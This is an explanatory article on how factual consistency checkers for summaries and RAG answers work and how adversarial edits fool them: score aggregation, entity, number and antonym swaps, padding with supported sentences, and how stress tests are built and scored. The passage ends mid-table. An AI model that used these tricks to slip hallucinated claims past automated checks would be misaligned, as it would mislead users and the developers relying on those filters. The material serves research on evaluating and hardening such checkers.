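# Adversarial perturbations and stress tests that fool factual consistency checkers

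## How factual consistency checkers work and why small edits can fool them

A factual consistency checker is a program that judges whether a source document supports a piece of generated text, and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use checkers to test the output of systems that summarise documents or answer questions from retrieved passages. The language models in those systems sometimes add things that the source does not contain, and comparing every output with its source by hand takes too long. Research papers also call these programs factuality metrics, faithfulness metrics or groundedness evaluators. The text being checked is called the claim, whether it is one sentence, a summary or an answer.

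Some of the mistakes that factual consistency checkers make are easy to cause on purpose. Changing one number in a correct summary can leave its score nearly unchanged, while rewording the summary without changing its meaning can lower it sharply. Researchers call such deliberate edits adversarial perturbations, and a stress test is a collection of them with known right answers. Why the edits work depends on what the checkers compute.

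### Support, truth and entailment

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the explanatory page of a public benchmark for checkers, defines each test case as a set of source documents D, a claim c, and a yes-or-no label y that records whether D supports c. The label depends only on D and c, not on outside facts. If a source reports that a ferry reopened on Monday, and the claim adds, correctly, that the ferry dates from 1998, the right label is still "no". Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, describe this as the difference between accuracy and consistency, since a summary with correct background information from elsewhere is accurate but inconsistent. They left accuracy aside because earlier research had found that when summarisers went beyond their sources, they were mostly wrong. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) applies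 the same rule to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches passages and then writes an answer from them.

Checkers formalize "supports" as entailment. In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. By the time of *SummaC*, large collections of labelled sentence pairs had brought NLI models close to human performance. A checker needs only two outcomes, so it counts entailment as support and both contradiction and the open case as lack of support. The ferry's date of construction therefore fails in the same way as a wrong reopening day would. Researchers still distinguish intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the source, for instance by swapping buyer and seller, from extrinsic errors, which add material that the source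 lacks.

### Scoring a claim sentence by sentence

Off-the-shelf NLI models performed poorly when given the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis. In a 2020 test that Laban and colleagues cite, one model reached 52% accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, barely better than guessing. Laban and colleagues attributed the problem to length, because the models had been trained on pairs of single sentences and failed on documents of fifty sentences or more. In their example, an NLI model given a whole document and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although no sentence in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

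Their remedy was to cut both texts into sentences. The NLI model scores every pairing of a source sentence with a claim sentence, which gives a grid of entailment probabilities. Write $E_{ij}$ for the probability that source sentence $i$ entails claim sentence $j$, with $M$ sentences in the source and $N$ in the claim. The zero-shot version of SummaC, which needs no further training, then computes

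$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\max_{1\le i\le M} E_{ij}$$

For each claim sentence, the checker keeps the score of the source sentence that best supports it, then averages these scores across the claim. Any rule that combines many sentence-pair scores into one number is called aggregation.

In this made-up example, the source has three sentences: "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday after a two-week closure. Engineers replaced one of its four engines. The operator kept ticket prices unchanged." The claim is "The ferry resumed service on Monday. Engineers replaced one of its engines." An NLI model might produce the following probabilities, which are also invented.

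| Source sentence | "The ferry resumed service on Monday." | "Engineers replaced one of its engines." |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed service on Monday | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Replaced one of four engines | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Ticket prices unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The score is the average of 0.97 and 0.95, which is 0.96. If the user sets the cut-off at, say, 0.5, the claim passes.

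Changing "one of its engines" to "two of its engines" is a label-changing edit because the source supported the original claim but does not support the new one, so the verdict should change. If the NLI model handles the new sentence correctly and gives it a best score of only 0.08, the average is (0.97 + 0.08) / 2 = 0.525, and the claim still passes. This is a false acceptance, meaning that the checker labels an unsupported claim as supported. The averaging causes the error, since the sentence-level model was right. The summary in *SummaC* has the same problem. Its three sentences had best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67 even though nothing supports the last sentence. Anyone can therefore raise a bad claim's score by padding it with well-supported sentences.

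A label-preserving edit doesn't change whether the source supports the claim, so the verdict shouldn't change either. For example, "The boat was running again on Monday. Engineers swapped out one engine" means the same thing as the original claim. If the unfamiliar wording lowers the NLI model's best scores to 0.50 and 0.44, the average falls to 0.47 and the checker rejects a supported claim, which is a false rejection. According to Do Rosario and Atef, a false rejection leads to a retry or a hedge shown to the user, whereas a false acceptance lets a hallucination through marked as approved.

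Laban and colleagues knew that taking the single highest score was fragile, because one outlier in a column decides the outcome. Their trained version, SummaC-Conv, sorts all the scores in a column into 50 bins and passes the resulting histogram through one small learned layer, so the result depends on the whole distribution of scores. It still averages over the claim sentences. In 2021 it had the best result on their collection of six datasets, with a balanced accuracy of 74.4% (the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected).

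### Other ways to build a checker

Question-answering checkers use one model to write questions and another to answer each question twice, once from the source and once from the claim, then compare the two sets of answers. If the question were how many engines the engineers replaced, the model would find "one" in the ferry source and "two" in the altered claim, and the mismatch would lower the score. QuestEval, from 2021, draws questions from both texts, so it also penalises a summary for omitting source content. QAFactEval followed in 2022. The method works only if a question covers the altered detail and the answering model answers it correctly from both texts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, cite a 2023 finding by Kamoi and colleagues that such checkers could predict whether a summary as a whole was factual but failed to pick out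 the wrong words, and that simple exact matching did better.

A third group consists of models trained for the task itself. The developers of FactCC (2020) generated about a million training examples by rule. They paraphrased sentences to make consistent examples (label-preserving edits) and negated or otherwise changed them to make inconsistent ones (label-changing edits). They hoped that a model that could tell these apart would also detect the errors that real summarisers make. AlignScore (2023) fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa on a range of related tasks and adds its own splitting and averaging of sentences. MiniCheck (2024) fine-tunes another language model, Flan-T5, on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. It roughly matched GPT-4, then a leading general model, at a small fraction of the cost.

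An LLM judge consists of a general language model and a prompt instructing it to decide whether the source supports the claim. Do Rosario and Atef told their judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to use only the evidence and to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing, contradicted, embellished, or wrong in a number or date. Before publishing, they found that this list omitted wrong names, which the rival system's instructions included. They added wrong names and reran the judge, since swapped names account for a large share of the unsupported claims in some of the test data. An LLM judge also has extensive knowledge of the world, which it must ignore when checking a claim against the source. Smaller checkers have this weakness to a lesser degree.

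"Decision models" arrived in 2026. Ollama (2026), which distributes software for running models locally, describes them as models that answer yes-or-no questions, choose between options or give scores about a text, with a probability for every option. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* similarly says that a developer sends its model Jev a text and typed questions and gets back structured answers that code can use directly. Decision models are often ordinary language models adapted to return probabilities instead of writing text. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Nimble-9B-v3*, for instance, is an add-on to the open model Qwen3.5-9B that returns a probability for each permitted answer. To use a decision model as a checker, the developer supplies the source and the claim and offers two answers, supported and not supported. The attraction is price. In Do Rosario and Atef's comparison, Jev cost about 5 cents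 per thousand claims and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93. But passing the claims Jev was least sure about to the LLM judge gained no more than passing on a random share of the same size, and a model can be fooled by a claim without being unsure about it.

### Shortcuts

None of these designs guarantees that the model compares meanings. A model trained on labelled examples learns whatever separates the labels, and in most datasets supported claims reuse more of the source's words than unsupported ones do. The model can therefore score well by relying on a surface feature such as word overlap. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut, and it works only when the feature matches whether the source supports the claim.

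The ferry claims show that word overlap with the source can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the original claim, eight out of ten pairs of neighbouring words within a sentence also occur in the source. The figure is still six out of ten for the false version with "two" engines, but only one out of ten for the reworded version, which is true to the source. A checker that used word overlap alone would rank the false claim far above the faithful paraphrase.

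How much do real checkers depend on such features? Ramprasad and Wallace came at this from several sides, with six checkers published between 2021 and 2024: QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck, GPT-4 with a scoring prompt, and UniEval, which turns evaluation into yes-or-no questions. They built a small neural network that never received the texts. Its inputs were a handful of measurements:

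- the overlap in word pairs between summary and source
- the share of the summary's names that occur in the source
- a similarity score between their sentences
- the proportions of new words and new sentences
- the ratio of the two lengths

The model was trained on human factuality labels from one group of datasets and tested on others. It did about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval on document summaries, and better than them on dialogue summaries. AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4 outperformed it.

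That result is stronger evidence about the benchmarks than about the checkers, because a checker might compare meanings well and still gain nothing from it on easy data. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore trained the same kind of network to predict the checkers' own scores. The correlations between predicted and actual scores were moderate to strong, and weakest for UniEval and GPT-4. They caution that these correlations make it possible that the checkers rely on surface features but do not establish that they do.

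The version of *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* presented at NeurIPS 2025 uses the small classifier to sort examples by difficulty. An example counted as easy if surface features were enough to get the right answer and hard if they were not, with a medium group in between. Each checker was then scored by ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is chance. Every checker, including LLM prompting, scored substantially lower on the hard group. Some drop was expected because examples can be hard for other reasons, such as mistaken human labels. Still, a checker that compared meanings would have no special reason to do worse on the examples where surface features fail.

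Evidence from ordinary model output supports the same conclusion. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five leading checkers on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and were biased against text that was heavily paraphrased or drew on distant parts of the source. Both biases would be expected of programs that look for a close, nearby match in wording.

### Where checkers stand in November 2026

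Researchers usually evaluate checkers on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Its test set has 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets, covering news summaries, meeting transcripts, Wikipedia citations and answers to questions. Its leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets with equal weight, because one dataset supplies more than half the claims. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50%.

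In mid-November 2026, decision models held the top five places by average score, from Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max at 79.5% to Liquid AI's d1-ultra at 78.5%. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, report 79.51% for a system that asks several models about each part of a claim and combines their answers by a fixed rule. They founded the company that sells the system, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim. Their 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, includes the scores of all five decision models, so the order at the top means little. The leading systems' scores also differ widely between datasets, at about 90% on one dataset of reasoning steps and about 60% on ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialists' questions.

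More telling is what the average is made of. Hobbs and Hinson used two commercial decision models, which they call Readers A and B without naming them, and they also scored each one alone on the full test set. Reader A kept 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones; Reader B kept 88.4% and caught 66.3%. About a third of the unsupported claims got through. On a sample of 2,992 claims they added Reader C, a general language model, and the profiles came out like this:

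| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

The last column hardly varies, while the two before it differ by around ten points. Do Rosario and Atef found the same pattern on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Jev and GPT-6 Astra had similar balanced accuracy (73.3% and 73.8%), but Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims (23.2%), while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 (14.1%).

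The practical effect of those rates depends on how common errors are. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims are unsupported, and the checker accepts 89% of the supported claims and catches 67% of the unsupported ones. It misses 33 unsupported claims and flags 166 claims, 99 of which are supported.

The readers are weakest on AggreFact-CNN, the one of the eleven datasets that matters most for small edits. It pairs full news articles with multi-sentence summaries, most of which are entirely accurate. Of its 57 unsupported summaries, Reader A caught 21 and Reader B caught 19. GauntletScore, which checks such summaries piece by piece, caught 33. Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents read a sample of the errors that GauntletScore caught and Reader A missed. They report that most were single wrong details in otherwise accurate text, such as two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer whom the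 article never names.

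## How a stress test is built, validated and scored

A benchmark of ordinary model output shows how often a checker errs but rarely why, because its summaries can differ in length, topic, style and number of mistakes, any of which may affect the score. A stress test removes most of these differences by changing one thing in a claim with a known label. The tester works out what the label should be after the change, runs the checker on both versions and compares the results. If the label has changed but the verdict hasn't, or the reverse, the checker has mishandled that edit. Working out the new label is the hard part, and some published tests have got it badly wrong.

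### Base claims

The original claims have to be correct before testers edit them. Testers often use the human-written summaries in a news dataset, but some of those contain information that isn't in the article. For this reason, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) built *BUMP* from CNN and Daily Mail summaries instead of a popular collection of BBC summaries. They admit that some of the summaries they used may be faulty too. But they added an error to each one, so the edited version is always worse than the original, and the two can be compared fairly even when the original is wrongly labelled "supported".

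Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) built AdvFact, the test collection in *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, from three kinds of base claim. Sentences copied from the source are certain to be supported by it, but they are easy for any checker that matches words. Human-written summaries reword the source more heavily. Machine-written summaries are closest to the text a checker is used on in practice, but someone has to label them first. The researchers applied four kinds of edit to each of six base sets, which gave 24 test sets.

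### Rules, language models and human writers

Applying rules is the easiest way to make edits in bulk. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues did this for FEVER, a competition in which systems search Wikipedia for evidence and then label a short claim as supported, refuted or undecided. They wrote 61 rules to transform the most common sentence patterns in FEVER's claims. One rule turns "X is a Y" into "There exists a Y called X", which keeps the label. Another inserts "not", which reverses it. The rules produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 originals. Because the rules match strings and ignore meaning, they turned "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

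Automatic paraphrasing did much worse in the same study. Thorne and colleagues inspected about 100 results from each method to see whether they were grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. Of the rule-made claims, 89.5% met all three criteria. Only 34% did when the paraphrasing method swapped words for dictionary synonyms, then translated the sentence into another language and back. SEARs, which searches for small rewordings that flip a given model's answer, reached 62.5% at best, after more than two months of computing. It often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted "only", and either change can alter the sentence's meaning.

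Language models have since made fluent edits easy to produce. In *AdvERSEM*, Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein (2025) had GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, convert each claim into a graph of who did what to whom, alter the graph as instructed, and write the result as a sentence. These sentences read better than rule-made ones usually do, but they may not mean what the instruction intended, and good grammar makes a wrong label harder to spot.

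Human writers cost the most per edit. Ma and colleagues paid 50 cents for each, at a rate of $15 an hour, so a writer had about two minutes to read an article and plant one error in its summary. Their 889 edits cost under $450, not counting the qualifying tests for writers or the time Ma and colleagues spent checking every edit. When they asked for a particular type of error, 16% of the edits contained another type. One writer, told to get a time, place or duration wrong, changed the value of a drug haul instead. Such a mistake does less damage than a wrong label on a machine-made edit, because the summary still contradicts its article and only the breakdown by error type is affected.

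### When the new label is wrong

Dhole and colleagues devised 17 kinds of graph edit, read through the results, and kept the 10 whose effect on the label they considered guaranteed. GPT-4o then compared each new claim with the original. The two claims had to entail each other after a label-preserving edit and contradict each other after a label-changing one. The researchers discarded any new claim that failed this check.

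Then they compared the surviving labels with human ones. People agreed with the automatic label in 23 of 24 label-preserving cases, but in only 13 of 33 label-changing cases. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure is roughly 25% to 56%, so at best little more than half of the label-changing edits had the right label.

Part of the trouble may be a gap in the filter's logic. If the source supports a claim, anything that contradicts the claim also contradicts the source, so the filter works. But if the source contradicts the claim, an edit that contradicts the claim can still be false. Suppose the ferry resumed service on Monday and the original claim is that it resumed on Tuesday. Changing Tuesday to Wednesday contradicts the original claim, so the edited claim passes the filter with the label "supported", though it is also false.

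Label-preserving edits can change the correct label, a problem that the near-perfect agreement hides. One of the AdvERSEM edits adds a phrase such as "according to industry insiders" and keeps the old label. Under the strict definition of support, adding an attribution that is not in the source makes a supported claim unsupported. A checker that rejects the edited claim could therefore be correct under that definition, even though the test counts the rejection as an error.

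An invalid edit looks exactly like a checker's mistake, because the tester sees only that verdict and label disagree. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let $a$ be the checker's true accuracy and $e$ the share of wrong labels. If the checker's errors have nothing to do with which labels are wrong, the test will report

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

If one label in ten is wrong, a perfect checker scores 90%. If 20 in 33 are wrong, as in the AdvERSEM sample, a perfect checker scores 39%, a checker that is right 80% of the time scores 44%, and random guessing scores 50%. When more than half the labels are wrong, more accurate checkers get lower scores.

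Dhole and colleagues therefore made a test set of 200 claims by hand. They applied each type of edit to the first 20 claims from a later FEVER test set, then corrected the results until every claim showed the intended change. GPT-4o, acting as the checker, got 76.3% of these right, compared with 57.9% on the automatically labelled edits of FEVER claims. Wrong labels probably explain some of that gap, though the two sets also contain different mixtures of edits.

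Simple rules are safer. Chen and colleagues inspected 50 edited claims of each type and found the right label on 98% of the changed numbers, 96% of the changed names, and 90% of both the antonym swaps and the shortened sentences. Grammar was correct in 82% to 92% of cases. With only 50 claims per type, a result of 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 96%. Shortening can make a supported claim unsupported. For example, deleting the "if" clause from "The ferry will stop if the strike goes ahead" leaves "The ferry will stop", which the source doesn't support.

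Wrong labels are also concentrated among the cases that good checkers appear to fail. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 project that re-examined 80 examples its three best checkers had all got wrong and found that the human label was wrong in 35 of them. As checkers improve, wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

### Potency and resilience

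How should one compare attacks when some produce far more invalid edits than others? Thorne and colleagues proposed a score called potency, which starts from how badly systems do on an attack's edits and then marks the attack down for invalid ones. For an attack $a$, a set of systems $S$, and a score $f$ between 0 and 1 that each system $s$ earns on the attack's claims,

$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl(1 - f(s,a)\bigr)$$

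where $c_a$ is the share of valid edits, estimated from a sample. Their $f$ gives credit only if a system finds both the right label and the right evidence, although the label "undecided" needs no evidence. They ran the attacks on six systems:

| How the claims were made | Average failure | Valid claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2% | 89.5% | 56.5% |
| No edit at all | 44.8% | 97.0% | 43.5% |
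| SEARs, best version | 57.8% | 62.5% | 36.2% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 65.6% | 34.0% | 22.3% |

The attack that used synonyms and back-translation caused the most failures but had the lowest potency, well below that of ordinary unedited claims. Ranking the attacks by failure rate alone would have put it first.

The discount is crude, however, because it can reward an attack that exposes no weakness. Suppose an attack has 40 valid edits and 60 invalid ones, and every system gets all the valid ones right and "fails" all the invalid ones. Its potency is still 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, had described a version without this flaw for the second FEVER competition. Judges first threw out the invalid claims, then the organisers computed the failure rate on the rest and multiplied it by the share accepted.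 Under that method, the attack in the example would score zero. This requires someone to read every claim, which is why the competition limited how many each team could submit.

Resilience is the corresponding score for a system. It averages the system's results over all attacks and gives each attack a weight equal to its share of valid edits:

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_a c_a\, f(s,a)}{\sum_a c_a}$$

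The system that placed fourth in the original competition had the highest resilience, 58.7%, compared with 51.1% for the original winner. Some of that advantage came from answering "undecided" on most of the rule-made claims, since that answer earns credit on undecided claims without requiring any evidence. Whether a user would call this resilience depends on what happens to the claims the system declines to judge.

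### Three measures and when they disagree

Most stress tests of checkers use one of three measures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected, so it needs a cut-off that turns scores into yes or no. ROC AUC needs no cut-off because it measures how often a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one, comparing claims across all sources and counting ties as half. Pairwise ranking accuracy, which Ma and colleagues call consistency, is the share of minimal pairs in which the supported claim scores higher. A minimal pair is two claims about the same source that differ by a single edit, one supported and one not.

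A checker can do perfectly on the last measure and poorly on the other two. Here are invented scores for four minimal pairs:

| Source | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry notice | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Council minutes | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Match report | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Clinic leaflet | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In every row, the supported claim scores higher than the unsupported one, so pairwise ranking accuracy is 100%. But the unsupported claim about the ferry scores higher than the supported claims about the council, the match and the clinic. If each supported claim is compared with each unsupported claim, the supported one scores higher in 10 of the 16 pairs, so ROC AUC is 0.625. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts three of the four supported claims and two of the four unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 62.5%, and no other cut-off does better.

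Real checkers show the same split between pairwise accuracy and ROC AUC. BARTScore, which measures how probable a summarising model finds the summary given the article, ranked 91.9% of the pairs correctly in the larger part of BUMP, more than any of the other 11 measures that Ma and colleagues tried in 2022, but its ROC AUC was only 60.1%. Its scores evidently depend on much besides whether the article supports the summary, such as how predictable the wording is. Those influences cancel out within a minimal pair because both summaries share them. Q², a checker built on question answering, showed the opposite pattern, with the second-lowest pairwise accuracy (65.7%) and the second-highest ROC AUC (64.2%). Ties are a likely reason, since both summaries get the same score if none of its questions involves the edited word. A tie counts as a failure in pairwise ranking but as half correct in ROC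 AUC.

The right measure depends on how the checker will be used. A system that writes several summaries of one article and keeps the best needs a checker that ranks summaries of the same source well. A filter that blocks unsupported answers before users see them applies one cut-off to every source, so high pairwise accuracy is weak evidence that a checker will work there.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can be misleading when most or all claims in a test set have the same label. Many edits produce such sets, because swapping a word for its antonym gives only unsupported claims and cutting a detail gives only supported ones. If every claim is unsupported, a checker that rejects everything scores 100%. Balanced accuracy is undefined on that set, because it averages the shares of supported and unsupported claims judged correctly, and there are no supported claims.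 Chen and colleagues reported plain accuracy for this reason. On a set of BBC summaries in which 92% of the claims were unsupported, the question-answering checker FEQA had an accuracy of 91.6%, the highest of the six checkers they tested. They attribute this to FEQA's tendency to reject heavily reworded claims. When they shortened the supported summaries from that set and tested FEQA on those alone, its accuracy fell to 4.2%. A tester has to report both the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims rejected to detect this tendency.

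### Adding errors one at a time

A good score should also fall further as a text gets worse. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, made this one of five conditions for a factuality metric:

- Its scores should lie between an upper reference point, the score of a good summary, and a lower one, the score of an unrelated summary.
- Its scores should fall as errors accumulate.
- It should respond to every type of error.
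- It should behave this way across different kinds of text.
- It should agree with human judgement.

To test these conditions, they took 500 human-written summaries from each of three collections (one-sentence BBC summaries, longer news summaries, and summaries of conversations) and inserted up to one, two or three errors. Some errors changed names and other entities, while others made changes such as negating a verb or replacing an adjective with its opposite. They then correlated the number of errors with the average score of each of ten metrics. A good metric would have a correlation near −1.

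ROUGE-1, which counts words shared between two texts, should have fallen as errors were added to the BBC summaries, but it rose when the errors did not involve entities. Its average was 10.61 before any edit, and 10.76, 10.86 and 10.92 with one, two and three such errors. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of shared words, rose as well. A negation adds common words like "not", which a long article is likely to contain, so the error can raise an overlap score. FEQA fell from 27.9 to 15.8 with three wrong entities, but only to 26.1 with three errors of other kinds.

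Correlations from this test make metrics look more sensitive to errors than they are. Each correlation is calculated from only three average scores, and with three points almost any steady decline gives a value close to −1. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, had a correlation of −1.00 on the BBC summaries, although three non-entity errors lowered its score by only 0.5 points, from 83.8 to 83.3. An unrelated summary scored 80.1. The average can also fall slightly while many individual summaries score higher with errors added.

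Gabriel and colleagues also labeled errors in 500 model-generated summaries, where the correlations between metric scores and error counts nearly disappeared. BERTScore's correlation with the human error counts was −0.17 on BBC summaries and +0.03 on conversation summaries. FEQA's correlation went from −1.00 with inserted errors to +0.04 on the model-generated BBC summaries. Some of this drop occurs because these correlations use individual summaries instead of averages. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, which had failed the controlled test on BBC summaries, also had the wrong sign on the model-generated ones, so inserted errors were good at exposing bad metrics but much less reliable at identifying good ones.

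### Five levels of corruption

Gharsallah and colleagues, at the French research school EURECOM, applied the idea to language models in a 2026 paper that reports experiments from 2025. Unlike the other tests here, theirs gives the checker no source document, only a gold answer, which is a short text that the dataset treats as correct and complete. An answer can therefore lose marks for leaving something out, whereas a claim checked against a source only needs support for what it states.

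The test began with 100 questions that people had typed into Google, with answers drawn mostly from Wikipedia. For each question, a language model paraphrased the gold answer to make level A0. A grammar-based program then marked the factual pieces of the answer, such as dates, quantities and objects of verbs, and dropped any that shared a word with the question. The language model ranked the remaining pieces by importance. The program kept a top portion, such as the top 80%, and divided it into four groups that each mixed major and minor details. The language model then replaced one group at a time with plausible falsehoods to make levels A1 to A4. Each level keeps the errors of the one before, so A4 contains the most. In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776, A2 also changes the year to 1781, and by A4 the answer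 says the colonies broke free from Spanish rule.

Two evaluators compared the machine-made versions with a human expert's for 20 questions, without knowing which was which, and judged which version better fitted its intended level. Of the 100 comparisons, 85 ended in a tie. When the evaluators did express a preference on the four corrupted levels, they slightly favoured the machine. They barely agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.113, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The result supports the view that the machine did no worse than the expert, but it is weaker evidence that either set of levels was right.

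Some levels are plainly flawed. In an answer about who breaks ties in the US Senate, one of the two changes at A1 turns "a total of 264 times" into "approximately 264 times", which is hardly an error, and the answer to the question stays correct. In another answer, A1 credits a song to Henry Bishop, but the next sentence still describes how Stephen Foster composed it. A checker could mark that answer down for contradicting itself without looking at the gold answer.

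Gharsallah and colleagues tested three types of checker. RAGAS, a widely used toolkit, has a language model split both answers into small claims and compare them one by one. A cheaper variant uses an open language model to split the answers and an NLI model to compare the claims. The third type is an LLM judge that scores the whole answer from 1 to 5. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship between scores and levels is to a straight line, while Kendall's tau depends only on their order. For both, −1 is ideal.

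| Checker | Language model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Splitting plus NLI | Gemma 3 12B | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Splitting plus NLI | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| LLM judge (best of six) | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| LLM judge (worst of six) | Prometheus 2 7B | −0.62 | −0.70 |

The judges were open models of modest size, far weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so the table does not show how a current judge would perform. The design also favours checkers that count, because each level is defined by how many pieces have changed, and RAGAS in effect reports the proportion that still match. Its average score drops from 1 to about 0.2, close to the share of facts that the procedure leaves unchanged. The judges' instructions, by contrast, reserve the lowest mark for answers that are "mostly factually incorrect". A judge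 that gives this mark to both A3 and A4 may have followed its instructions exactly, but it loses points for not separating them.

The two rows for Llama 3.3 70B are more informative because the language model is the same in both. It tracked the levels better when it only split the answers and a small NLI model did the comparison than when it judged whole answers itself.

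## Changed names, numbers and antonyms

The simplest label-changing edits swap one name for another, change a number or date, or replace a verb or adjective with its opposite, leaving the rest of the claim unchanged. Language models make similar mistakes on their own. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) measured which kinds of names and figures models most often get wrong in factual text, and grouped the errors into facts moved from one entity to another, wrong numbers, and invented details.

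### How testers make the edits

Chen and colleagues automated all three edits for AdvFact, their 2021 test collection. A tagging program marks the names, numbers, verbs and adjectives in a claim. The software replaces a name with a random one of the same type, such as a person or place, from the source. It changes numbers in the same way, or puts "after" or "more than" in front of the existing figure. For antonyms, it replaces a word with an opposite listed in the WordNet database.

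Suppose the source about the Harwick ferry reads: "The Harwick ferry resumed service on Monday after a two-week closure. The Selby ferry now faces a six-week closure." The three edits then look like this:

| Edit | Claim | Word pairs also in the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | The Harwick ferry resumed service after a two-week closure. | 7 of 8 |
| Entity | The Selby ferry resumed service after a two-week closure. | 7 of 8 |
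| Number | The Harwick ferry resumed service after a six-week closure. | 7 of 8 |
| Antonym | The Harwick ferry suspended service after a two-week closure. | 5 of 8 |

The entity and number swaps do not change the overlap. To catch them, a checker has to work out that, in the source, the two-week closure is Harwick's and the six-week one is Selby's. If the edit had inserted a Dover ferry instead, searching the source for "Dover" would have exposed the change.

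Automatic swaps can also be too easy to detect. One of AdvFact's antonym edits produces a claim that children decorated eggs on the south lawn of the "black house". *SFAD* (2026), which uses entity swaps to make false training examples, changes a footballer's economics degree from Keio University to one from Vitesse Arnhem, a football club named in the same article. A language model could reject either claim from general knowledge, without reading the source.

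A checker can't judge a number only by whether it appears in the source, because a claim can misuse a figure from the source or correctly use one that isn't there. For example, a source that reports 950 passengers supports "more than 900" but not "more than 1,000". A checker that looks for a matching figure rejects the first claim, and one that accepts any nearby figure accepts the second. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) describe the second mistake in a model they had retrained, which took "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million".

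AdvFact therefore includes label-preserving versions of two of the edits. For example, it shortens "Isaiah Washington" to "Isaiah" and changes "in October 2002" to "before May 2003". It has no label-preserving version of the antonym swap because Chen and colleagues found that replacing a word with a synonym can introduce an error.

### The mistakes behind AdvFact

Chen and colleagues chose their edits by studying 140 mistakes that FactCC had made on two sets of machine-written summaries. They picked FactCC because it was the most accurate of their six checkers on most of the human-labelled sets. A mistake could have more than one cause, and the causes divided as follows:

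| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The claim leaves out a detail | 31.4% |
| The claim refers to a person or thing by another name | 17.0% |
| A different verb, adjective or common noun | 12.4% |
| More complex rewording | 11.8% |
| The human label is wrong | 9.8% |
| The evidence comes after the point where FactCC cuts off the source | 3.3% |
| The claim needs a numerical inference | 1.3% |
| The claim needs background knowledge | 0.7% |
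| Other | 12.4% |

FactCC accepted a claim that a Japanese court had ordered the restart of two nuclear reactors, when the court had halted the restart. It also rejected the statement that Italy announced the end of its "Mare Nostrum" operation in 2014, although the source gave the date as October 31, 2014.

The percentages fit a total of 153 causes, of which numerical inference would account for two. AdvFact's number edits can show how well a checker handles changed figures, but they don't show that such figures caused many of its mistakes on these summaries. Chen and colleagues based their edits on the most common causes that rules could imitate, and added number edits. The fourth edit, which shortens a claim, tests for false rejections and belongs with harmless rewording.

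### Six checkers and four test sets

Besides FactCC and the question-answering checker FEQA, they tested DAE, which checks each grammatical link between two words, and three NLI models built on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. FaccTe, one of AdvFact's four base sets of machine-written summaries, contains 503 sentences from ten systems, labelled for the original FactCC project. On FaccTe and its edited versions, the checkers had these accuracies:

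| Checker | Unedited | Antonyms | Numbers | Entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 86.08% | 12.99% | 55.15% | 86.59% |
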